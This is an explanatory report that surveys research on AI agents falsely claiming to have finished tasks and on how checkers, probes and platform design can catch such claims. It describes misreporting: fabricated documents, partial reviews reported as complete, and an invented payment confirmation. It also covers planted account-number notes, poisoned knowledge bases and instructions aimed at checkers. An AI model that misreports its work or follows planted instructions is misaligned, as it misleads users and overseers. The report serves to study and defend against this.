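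Lying also requires an intention to mislead. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a record of actions cannot establish intent. Some behaviour looks deliberate, though. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes assistants that could not obtain a document, wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested filename and used it as if it were the original. The owner's supplier goes unpaid whether the assistant lied or made a mistake, and most of the measurements only compare the assistant's report with what happened.

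### How often failed tasks end with a claim of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs whose outcomes a program had already checked. The larger set contains 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench by eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The assistants failed 1,730 tasks. In 616 of these failures (35.6%), the closing message claimed success. In 753 (43.5%), it admitted failure or transferred the customer, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of failures with a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

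The other set comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and music. Here the assistant ends by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. The assistant wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs where it recorded a status. These figures cover only the two assistant designs that sometimes wrote "fail", because the other two wrote "success" every time they finished. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all far behind current ones.

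Both percentages are shares of failures, so they don't give the chance that a claim of success is false. If all 8,146 successful runs on τ²-bench ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false (616 of 8,762). Customers who believe such a claim will usually be right, which makes the false ones harder to notice.

The τ²-bench labels are also somewhat rough. Advani searched the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "has been processed", and people agreed with the labels in 91.5% of 200 cases. But a run could get the label even if the assistant truthfully reported one change and missed another.

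False claims made up only 3% of failures in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in retail. In telecom, the simulated user can check the state of the phone. Advani suggests that an independent check may discourage false claims, but he cannot rule out other causes because only one domain has such a check.

### False claims in real programming work

For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 500 real sessions between programmers and their assistants and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports that qualified, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. One report may make many claims, and "unfaithful" includes claims that went beyond the evidence without being shown false, so this percentage is not the share of jobs left unfinished.

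To learn what kinds of false claim occur, they also collected cases in which a programmer had challenged a claim and the assistant had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they classified, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. This percentage does not measure how often assistants make false claims, because the sample contained only claims that the assistant had admitted were faulty. The sample also left out claims that no programmer had questioned.

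Many of the 235 false reports accompanied real work. In one case, the assistant merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the project's main repository instead of a contributor's copy, as the programmer had requested. She, or a check that counted passing tests, would still have found good evidence of progress.

After a programmer challenged a claim, sorting it out took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of the assistant's recorded time. The harm from claims that nobody caught is unknown.

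### Partial work reported as complete

An assistant may do part of a job but report that it did all of it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this with twelve models and five jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), and the prompt asked the assistant to say how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model.

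By this lenient standard, assistants still left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Another model compared each report with the list of unread files. It labelled the report an overclaim if the assistant claimed the review was complete, an omission if the assistant did not mention the gap, and an admission if the assistant disclosed it. Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions misleading, and together these made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

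| Model | Runs with an unread file | Of these, overclaims | Of these, omissions | Of these, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
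| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |

Gemini refused three of the jobs on security grounds, so its row covers 40 runs instead of 100. The four open-weight models were misleading in 65.0% to 85.1% of their incomplete runs. Grok rarely claimed a complete review but usually didn't mention the gap, so counting only false statements would understate how often it misled users.

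Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each job, and assistants that left files unread missed more of them. Assistants that read something from every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Those that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that somebody still had to check the rest.

These rates should not be applied to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly with Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. In a further experiment with six models, requiring the assistant to delegate to helper assistants led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of each model's remaining incomplete reviews were misleading.

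Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work, because an evaluator who reads only the report may prefer one that claims completeness. They did not test this. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce its o3 model's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

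### Reports made before the work is finished

On a longer task, the user or the surrounding software may need to track the assistant's progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had assistants on τ²-bench end every message to the customer with one of four tags, which meant that they were still gathering information, were ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. A program worked out the correct tag from the state of the system.

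GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right in only 5.8% to 11.5% of cases in the middle of a task. Among the five systems that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage the assistant had already passed, and the other 10% to 18% marked the task complete too early.

The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, showed a different pattern. It wrapped its tags in extra formatting, so a strict check marked them all wrong. With the formatting removed, its tags were right 100.0% of the time mid-task but only 48.1% of the time once the task was complete, when every wrong tag named an earlier stage. Some of these errors may come from the tag's meaning, since a model could reasonably avoid calling a case completed after handing it to a human. Understating progress is safer than falsely claiming success, but it can also cost money. If the assistant tells the owner that a completed payment is still pending,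 she may pay again.

A false report in the middle of a task can also mislead the assistant itself, because its own earlier text is part of what it reads next. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, traced this in a test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The assistant had to book a flight in a web browser and put it in the user's calendar:

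1. It clicked "Pay". The browser tool's response told it to take a snapshot to see what had changed, but it only waited.
2. It wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. No tool output contained such a message, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form.
3. It clicked again, took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details.
4. It created two events in a real Google calendar, with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed".
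5. It told the user that the booking was complete.

This is one run by an unnamed model, so it doesn't establish how often such false reports occur, but it shows how one can persist after the conversation ends. The user had asked for the calendar events, so an action firewall would probably have allowed them, and anyone who checked the calendar afterwards would have found what looked like independent confirmation.

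### Why a model that reads the transcript can be misled

A natural safeguard is to give the transcript to a second model and ask whether the assistant completed the task. Advani tried five such judges, with five prompts, on 295 runs from τ²-bench. He measured them by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

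The judges' best score, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the assistant's closing message. With the message included, the same judge scored 0.576. When the judges had the full task specification, which even the assistant had not had, their best score was 0.632.

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of finished work. Three of the judges gave runs that openly admitted failure a suspicion score 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that made confident claims, whatever the real outcome. An assistant that admitted failure therefore looked more suspicious to these judges than one that hid it.

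Confident wording can't be the only cause, though. When Advani removed everything the assistant had written and left only the user's requests and the tools' outputs, the best judge still scored only 0.605. On AppWorld, where judges saw only a list of calls, the best score was 0.537. Advani thinks these judges mistook a long series of calls for a finished task, even when the assistant had only read data.

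A much simpler program, which learned from labelled runs which words and word pairs go with false successes, did better, scoring 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks it had not seen. When it flagged a tenth of all runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half its flags were false alarms, and its score fell to 0.67–0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The program detects how failed runs tend to read in one line of business and does not check whether a refund exists.

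Later results suggest that better instructions and newer models help with detection. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the earlier records. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7%. Baek and colleagues used a judge that answered narrow yes-or-no questions about each task. It detected that a welcome email promised an attached handbook when the call that sent the email had no attachment.

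These successes don't show that GPT-6 Astra would have caught Advani's cases. In Yang and colleagues' study, people decided which claims were unfaithful by reading much the same records as the detector read. Advani took the correct answers from the final state of a database, which a transcript may not reveal.

### Reading the model's internal state

MCAIR uses the numbers that a model computes while it processes text, called its internal representations or hidden states. It works in four steps:

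1. At each step t of the task, the system records h_t, the hidden state at the end of the model's input.
2. It joins three pieces into one long list, z_t = [h₁ ; recent average ; h_t]. The first piece reflects the original request, the second is an average of the last two or three steps that gives later ones more weight, and the third is the current step.
3. A small classifier called a probe turns the list into a risk score between 0 and 1, risk_t = σ(w · z_t + b). It learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled runs, and the function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1.
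4. If the risk exceeds 0.5, the system tells the assistant to check its progress against the evidence it has obtained. It repeats the test on the final report before the user sees it.

Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe on 3,210 runs (940 of them unfaithful) by three small open models. Its AUROC was between 0.909 and 0.934, while the best judge for each model reached 0.825 to 0.844. They then tried the correction on two of the models under three prompts: one with pressure not to give up, one neutral, and one with instructions to report failures and limitations.

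| Prompt | Gemma3-12B, unfaithful runs | With MCAIR | Qwen3-8B, unfaithful runs | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 57.9% | 18.4% | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Honesty | 37.7% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The average drop is 40.6 percentage points. An instruction to be honest produced a good part of this drop by itself, and it needs no access to the model's internals. None of the three prompts made the assistant audit its work in every run, so the table can't show how much of the rest came from the probe and how much from the extra checking.

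The probe's score may also overstate how well it detects false reports. Xu and colleagues designed some tasks to fail by making a file or source unavailable, and every unfaithful run came from these tasks. The runs they kept with working tools were all faithful, so a probe could score well partly by recognising that something was broken. It also had to separate honest reports of failure from false ones, but the overall score doesn't measure the two skills separately.

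Only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states, so the workshop owner could not add MCAIR to a commercial assistant, though its provider might. The risk score also still comes from the model, so if the model misread a tool's output as a success, its hidden states might contain no warning.

### What assistants tell users after a denied call

When a firewall denies a call, it leaves work undone and so creates an opportunity for a false report. A strict policy would create many such opportunities. Sankar and colleagues found that LeanGuard would stop at least one call in 76.2% of ordinary DTap runs (1,419 of 1,862).

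Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what assistants tell their users after an action is blocked, and individual cases differ. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a guard wrongly blocked an approved refund three times, and the assistant passed the customer to a human. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), an assistant got round a denied edit and disclosed both the denial and the workaround in its report. The labelling guide in *HINTBench* (2026) gives an example of the opposite, in which an assistant receives a permission error and then says that it has changed the title.

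The closest measurement comes from Wang and colleagues. In scripted tasks, they took away a tool the assistant needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Across nine models, the rate of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was equally unfinished in both cases. They made both changes together, so the increase can't be attributed to the missing tool alone. Some models may have meant only that their own part was complete.

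The workshop's firewall creates similar conditions because the last step is the owner's confirmation. An assistant that considers its part finished may tell her that the invoice is on its way.

LeanGuard's read-only policy raised the failure rate on ordinary DTap tasks from 46.9% to 87.5%. If 35.6% of failures ended with a false claim of success, as on τ²-bench, such claims would appear in roughly 17% of runs without the firewall and 31% with it. The real increase could be much smaller, because an assistant can plainly see that a denied call failed, whereas many of Advani's assistants may not have noticed their mistakes. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that the increase could also be larger.

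Researchers could settle this by running the same tasks with the firewall on and off and comparing each reply with the log. The application could also show the owner the firewall's denial directly, regardless of what the assistant tells her.

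## Checking a reply against its sources

When an assistant summarizes nine emails, the emails are still available, so a second program can compare the summary with them. The usual method is claim-by-claim checking, in which the program splits the reply into single claims, looks for the source passage relevant to each one, and checks whether the passage supports it.

The method goes back to 2023, when FActScore divided sentences into "atomic facts". In the same year, Gao and colleagues measured how well citations supported whole sentences. *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports with sources, combines the two by scoring citations on atomic claims, because a source may support only part of a sentence.

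### Splitting the reply into claims

A checker that judges a whole reply at once can overlook one invented detail among many correct ones, according to *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026). The system in that paper copies each claim word for word. A model that paraphrased the claims might correct the mistake the check should find.

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) gives a typical procedure:

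1. Claude Opus 4.7 splits the answer into claims that each make one assertion and can stand alone, so that "it" becomes "the timber invoice". It skips hedges and framing.
2. For each claim, it lists the sources that the answer cited.
3. A model reads the claim with the cited passages and judges whether they support it. A claim without a citation automatically counts as unsupported, even if it is true.

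The scorer needs the complete source passages. In this study, it first used shortened text, which affected 128 of the 132 cited claims from one system and none of the 241 from the other, so the researchers had to score everything again.

The prompt for the third step usually allows more answers than yes or no. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), the models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it or was not enough to decide. The prompt told them to pay attention to numbers and units, and to use only the supplied evidence. The second rule stops a checker from accepting a claim just because it sounds familiar.

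### Supported share and coverage

Two fractions describe the result:

supported share = supported claims / all claims in the reply

coverage = important source points that the reply reports / all important source points

Suppose the workshop owner's mailbox contains no false note this time, but the assistant swaps two digits of the supplier's account number.

| Claim in the reply | What the sources contain | Verdict |
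|---|---|---|
| You have one bill to pay | One invoice among the weekend's messages | Supported |
| It is from your timber supplier | The supplier's covering note | Supported |
| It is for 4,800 euros | The same amount on the invoice | Supported |
| It is due on Friday | The same date on the invoice | Supported |
| The invoice is attached to the supplier's message | The attachment | Supported |
| The account ends in 4471 | An account ending in 4417 | Contradicted |
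| There is also a delivery notice | The notice | Supported |
| The newsletters ask for no payment | No request for payment | Supported |

The supported share is 7/8, or 87.5%. That is high, even though the one unsupported claim is the number that the owner will type into her bank's payment form. This measure gives that number the same weight as the delivery notice.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a comparison of benchmarks for detecting such errors, points out that the fraction also depends on how the program splits the reply. With the same wrong account number, the fraction falls to 6/7 (85.7%) if the program treats the amount and the due date as one claim, and rises to 15/16 (93.75%) if the assistant adds eight correct remarks about the newsletters.

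Coverage is meant to catch omissions, which the supported share does not measure. If the important points are the supplier, the amount, the due date and the account, the reply gets three of the four right, so its coverage is 75%. A reply that said only "You have a bill from your timber supplier" would have a supported share of 100% but a coverage of 25%. However, somebody has to choose which points are important, and that depends on the reader, as with the varnish that was unsafe for chopping boards.

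A system that optimises only the share of its claims that are supported may tell its user less. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) checked whether models' explanations of structured data had the right entities, numbers and types of claim, and then had the models repair what failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of claims that passed rose from 52.1% to 54.3%, but the number that passed fell by 0.47 per explanation. Gupta therefore recommends reporting the share together with the amount of output.

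### A planted account number gets full marks

If the attacker's note is back in the mailbox and the assistant writes that the account ends in 9082, the checker finds a passage about the supplier's account that gives this number. All eight claims are supported, so the supported share is 100%. This reply scores higher than the one with the swapped digits, even though following it would send 4,800 euros to a thief. With the swapped digits, the bank might reject the payment because no such account exists.

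The checker has worked correctly, because the reply is faithful to the attacker's note. A checker that follows the rule against outside knowledge measures only whether a reply is faithful to its sources. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that most research on automated fact-checking assumes honest sources, and that corrupted evidence carries through to the verdict.

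A search that collected every passage about the account would help somewhat, because the checker would also find 4417 on the invoice and could report a conflict. But the note is worded as an update that replaces the old number, so a checker could reasonably treat the number on the invoice as outdated.

He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested a checker against planted text. The system answered questions about British building standards, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and a small language model checked each answer against the passages it cited. He planted false passages in the style of the regulations. In the runs without a document filter, 115 wrong answers passed the check, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The checker's confidence scores were also higher for these, averaging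 0.74 compared with 0.64 for correct answers, because the planted passages stated the wrong values so directly.

The assistant's confidence was no better a guide to whether its answers were correct. It was asked to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and on the questions that the attack targeted, only 11.9% of the answers it rated 5 were correct.

One of He's attacks, which closely resembles the false bank note, was a fabricated notice that an amendment had changed a value. All 18 answers repeated it. Many also included the correct value, so a scoring program that checked only for that value marked them as right.

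An attacker can also write instructions to the checker, since it reads the same untrusted content as the assistant. *GPE* (2026) is a benchmark that contaminates the evidence for a claim while keeping the claim and its true label fixed. Some of its passages are made to look like official documents and contain instructions telling the checker which verdict to give.

### How accurate current checkers are

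Even with honest sources, checkers make many mistakes. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, collected 3,224 answers that models had written from supplied documents, and had people label every sentence. An answer counted as false if any sentence was unfaithful to the documents, and 35% of the answers were false by this standard. The best of six detectors was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a careful prompt. It caught 82% of the false answers, but only 60% of the answers it flagged were false, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the faithful ones.

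All six did worse when the source was longer than 5,000 characters, and a weekend's mail easily exceeds that. The task is also hard for people. Individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time after two rounds of training, so the benchmark combines several annotators' votes.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the researchers chose questions likely to produce errors. A newer detector from *Just Ask Jev* (2026) had a median AUROC of 0.823 on benchmarks of this kind (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and 0.755 on the hardest. It still ranks a fair number of faithful claims as more suspicious than false ones.

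Much higher scores have been reported, but some were measured on artificial errors. One detector in the study by Chen and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.996 on a benchmark of false answers that a model had written on request. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. The same kind of detector stayed below 0.7 on errors that models had made by themselves. *PARALLAX* (2026) attributes much of the field's reported progress to how benchmarks were built. All the methods it tested on RAGTruth, a set of natural errors, had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, which is about chance, whereas *Just Ask Jev* reports 0.788 or more on the same set. PARALLAX covered only open-weight models, so its result doesn't apply to every checker, but buyers should ask what kind of errors a vendor's score was measured on.

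Numbers need particular care, because a wrong number in a reply often appears somewhere in the sources. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. People labelled 211 numerical results and found 53 without proper support. In 47 of the 53, the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra computing work, when the matching entry in the files was a time of 1.57 seconds.

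In this study, a check that only tests whether a number appears in the sources accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. A similar check on the owner's files would accept 1,200 euros as the price of the timber because that figure appears there as her rent.

Two better checkers had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted 95% of the properly supported numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. A program that compared the words around each number with the labels in the files accepted only 7 of the 53, but it also accepted only half of the supported numbers. In the data that the researchers had not used for tuning, 52 numbers passed both checkers, and 51 of these were right.

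### What a citation beside a claim is worth

Assistants that search the web often attach links to their claims so that readers can check them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes links to pages that do not exist from links to pages that do not support the claim. Invented pages are now fairly rare. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that they made up 1% to 2% of links.

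Missing support is much more common. Amani and colleagues studied conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had donated, and also put 1,000 prompts to models from the same companies. They split the replies into claims and compared each claim with the pages the search had returned:

- The citation right after the claim supported 30% to 46% of claims.
- Other citations in the reply supported some of the rest.
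- For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only in search results that the reply did not cite.
- At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything the search returned.

The models that made these judgments agreed with people in 93% of the cases compared. An unsupported claim can still be true, since the assistant may have learned it in training. On average, though, unsupported claims scored lower for factual accuracy.

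Other studies measure citation accuracy, the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. That measure leaves out claims with no citation, so the percentages tend to be higher.

| Study | What it covered | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepTRACE* (2025) | Three assistants that answer from a web search | 40–68% |
| *DeepTRACE* (2025) | "Deep research" modes, which write long reports | 79.1% for GPT-5, 40% or less for the weakest |
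| *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) | Research agents and models with web search | 78% for OpenAI's research agent, 94% for Claude with search |

*DeepTRACE* (2025) and *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) used different tasks, products and judges, and the gap between their results suggests that no single figure should be quoted as the rate for "AI assistants". The number of links is also a poor guide to their quality. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Google's research agent gave the most supported citations, about 111 per report, but its citation accuracy was well below that of Perplexity's agent.

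Both studies tested products from 2025, as did the news study by the EBU and BBC, in which sourcing problems were also common.

An accurate citation can also lead to a bad source. *Assessing Web Search* (Vykopal et al., 2026) therefore scores the credibility of an assistant's sources separately from its agreement with them, and found that GPT-4o cited non-credible sources more often on sensitive topics. If the owner's assistant had cited the attacker's note for the account ending in 9082, the citation would have counted as accurate, as would a citation for Rivlin's false cruise number that linked to the page where a scammer had posted it. But if the owner had opened the citation, she could at least have seen that the account number came from a separate message.

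### Why most warnings are false alarms

A checker that judges most replies correctly can still be wrong about most of the replies it flags. If 20 of 1,000 replies are false, a checker that catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones will flag 18 false replies and 49 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False replies | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| True replies | 49 | 931 | 980 |
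| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or 27%. In general, if p is the share of replies that are false, c the share of those that the checker catches, and a the share of true replies that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·a).

True replies are so much more common that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than correctly flagging a large share of the false ones.

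The checker is still useful, because it lowers the rate of false replies from one in 50 to about one in 470 among the replies it does not flag. But somebody has to review the flags. At five minutes each, 67 flags take more than five and a half hours, about four of them spent on replies that were fine. A bookkeeper who has just cleared three false alarms has good reason to hurry over the fourth flag, which may mark a wrong account number. If she skips half the flags at random, about nine of the errors the checker found will still get through.

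At its error rates, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge would flag about 300 of the same 1,000 replies, 16 of them correctly.

Checking each claim separately can cause more true replies to be wrongly flagged. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, a true reply with eight claims has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of getting at least one false flag. Of 980 such replies, about 330 would be wrongly flagged.

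Developers can reduce false alarms by letting the checker miss more false replies. A checker that caught 70% of the false replies and wrongly flagged 1% of the true ones would raise about 24 flags, 14 of them correct, but it would miss six false replies instead of two. Developers can also limit the checker to claims about accounts, amounts and recipients, where a mistake is expensive.

In two studies, a label such as "not confirmed" would have been accurate for the claims that the software could not confirm, but "false" would usually have been wrong. He's checker withheld 73% of the answers when nobody had planted anything, because it could not confirm them from the cited text. It found no contradictions in the main experiment. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, most of the numbers that the cautious program did not certify were properly supported.

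The calculation also assumes that the checker can recognise 90% of the false replies. It is unlikely to recognise one that faithfully repeats planted text. If five of the 20 false replies do this, the checker will catch 13 or 14 instead of 18.

### Evidence that the attacker could not write

To catch those five, the owner needs evidence from outside the mailbox. Her record of past payments shows that the account ending in 9082 is new. She can't tell from the record whether the supplier has changed banks, but a new account is reason enough for a phone call. If ten of 1,000 invoices come with a new account, she makes ten calls. That is far less work than looking into 67 flags, and every call concerns money about to go to an account she has never used.

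The call works only if she takes the phone number from an old invoice or a contract. A number in the note may connect her to the attacker, just as Rivlin's search result connected him to a scammer. The payment record also needs protection from the attacker. If the assistant updates the supplier's details whenever someone requests it by message, the record will contain 9082 too, and the comparison will show no mismatch.

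A second model is a tempting alternative because it costs almost nothing. How much it adds depends on whether it fails on the same replies as the first:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) · P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their failures are unrelated, 1% of errors get past both. If the second misses every error that the first misses, 10% still get past both, so adding the second checker doesn't help.

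The failures are probably almost unrelated for the swapped digits, since another model is unlikely to misread 4417 in the same way. But they are almost completely linked for the planted account, because a model from a different company would read the same note and find the same support for 9082, and three more models would too. Asking the first model to look again has the same problem. Agreement between the two checkers in the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed that a number matched the recorded experiment, but the experiment itself could still have been unsound.

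A list of approved documents can supply the outside information in advance. In He's tests, a filter that admitted only listed documents raised the share of correct answers under attack from about 42% to 86%, and the system still answered every question. The filter did not judge content, so it excluded a genuine new amendment, as it would a planted one, until somebody added the genuine one to the list. Some text from unlisted documents, both genuine and planted, still reached the model through summaries that the filter did not cover.

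The workshop's equivalent is a list of supplier accounts that the owner changes only after a phone call. The owner can keep such a list because there are few accounts and each is either right or wrong. Most of what an assistant tells its user can't be checked against such a record. If an employer's assistant recommends one of forty applicants, for example, somebody has to read the CVs to check the choice.

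## Showing records and quotations instead of the model's own words

A list of supplier accounts protects the workshop owner only if she sees what is on it. If the assistant paraphrases the list, it may swap two digits in an account number or leave the number out, just as it may with an email. The platform (the ordinary software around the model) can avoid this by showing some content itself. It can copy quotations from a message, fill in values from a record, read a task's status from a log, and build a confirmation screen from the exact call.

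### Quotations copied by code

One method lets the model write the quotation and then checks it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested this with 14 models and 222 questions about American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes:

1. The model receives a question and the relevant sections of the guidelines.
2. It writes each claim as a sentence, followed by a marker with the section's identifier and a short quotation.
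3. Code searches that section for the quotation. It accepts an exact match, a match that differs only in capitals or minor symbols, or a match with an ellipsis in the middle.
4. A second model reads the claim and the accepted quotations, and judges whether they support every point of the claim.

In the other method, code copies the quotation from the source, so the model never writes it. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers, splits each document into sentences. The model's answer points to some of them, and code extracts their text. Anthropic guarantees that every citation points to a real passage. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, credits the pattern to Matt Yeung, who called it Deterministic Quoting.

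If the model writes the quotation, how well a check catches errors depends heavily on how strict the match is. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges how new a research paper's ideas are, accepts quotations whose words mostly match the source. A check like that would probably accept an invoice line with two digits of the account number swapped, since every other word agrees. But if the model judges that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty and no quotation passes the check, OpenNovelty's code withdraws the judgement.

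A quotation can match its source exactly and still reverse the meaning. The varnish supplier wrote "Do not use it on surfaces that touch food", but a reply could quote only "use it on surfaces that touch food". Anthropic's feature avoids this when it splits documents into sentences, because the model then can't cite less than a whole sentence. It can't cite images, though, so it can't quote an account number that appears only in a scanned invoice.

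Most models in the test by Zhang and colleagues quoted accurately, but their quotations often covered only part of the claim.

| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
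| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The accompanying quotation supports the drug, the dose and the purpose but doesn't mention the twelfth week. Of the model's 401 claims that weren't fully supported by their quotations, 347 added details like this. Others made a recommendation stronger, applied it to more patients, or presented an association as a cause. Across all 14 models, a quotation contradicted its claim in only two of 7,049 cases.

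Zhang and colleagues had another model search the sections Claude Opus 5 had read and pick out any passages that backed up its unsupported additions. The last column shows that most of the missing evidence was there, so Claude Opus 5 had mostly reported the guidelines correctly but quoted too little of them. A prompt that asked for support on every point helped most models, though a gap remained.

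These were favourable conditions, because the researchers generated the questions from the guidelines and so knew that the answers were there.

### Placeholders that the platform fills in

The model can also leave a gap in its reply for the platform to fill. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this as a protection against prompt injection. It uses two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. For a request to summarise the latest email, it works like this:

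1. The privileged model, the only one that can call tools, asks for the latest email under the name VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores its summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model writes a reply that introduces the summary and contains the name VAR2.
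6. The controller replaces the name with the summary and shows the result to the user.

An instruction hidden in an email never reaches the model that can act on it. But the user still reads a summary written by a model that did read the email, and the instruction can make that summary false. Willison acknowledges that such a summary could trick the user, for example into pasting private data into an attacker's website.

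A placeholder protects the reply as well only if it stands for something that no model wrote. For example, the owner's assistant can write "The account on file is" followed by a placeholder, and code can insert the number from her supplier list, so the model can't swap the digits.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a similar rule for an assistant that compiles bibliographies. The assistant writes small programs to search, sort and filter records from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it would write anything other than a fetched DBLP record to the finished file. This prevents the assistant from inventing papers, though it can still pick irrelevant ones.

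Placeholders don't stop the model from typing a value itself, even one it has never seen. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that removes protected data before an assistant reads it. In four of 1,065 runs, the assistant's final answer still contained a protected email address it had never seen. It had worked out the address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. A platform that supplies account numbers should therefore also block or mark any that appear in the model's own text.

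Hiding content from the main model also limits what it can do. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two successors to Willison's pattern. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES lets the main model read a hidden variable but then restricts its later actions. Placeholders can protect the account number in the owner's reply, but some model still has to decide which of her messages are bills.

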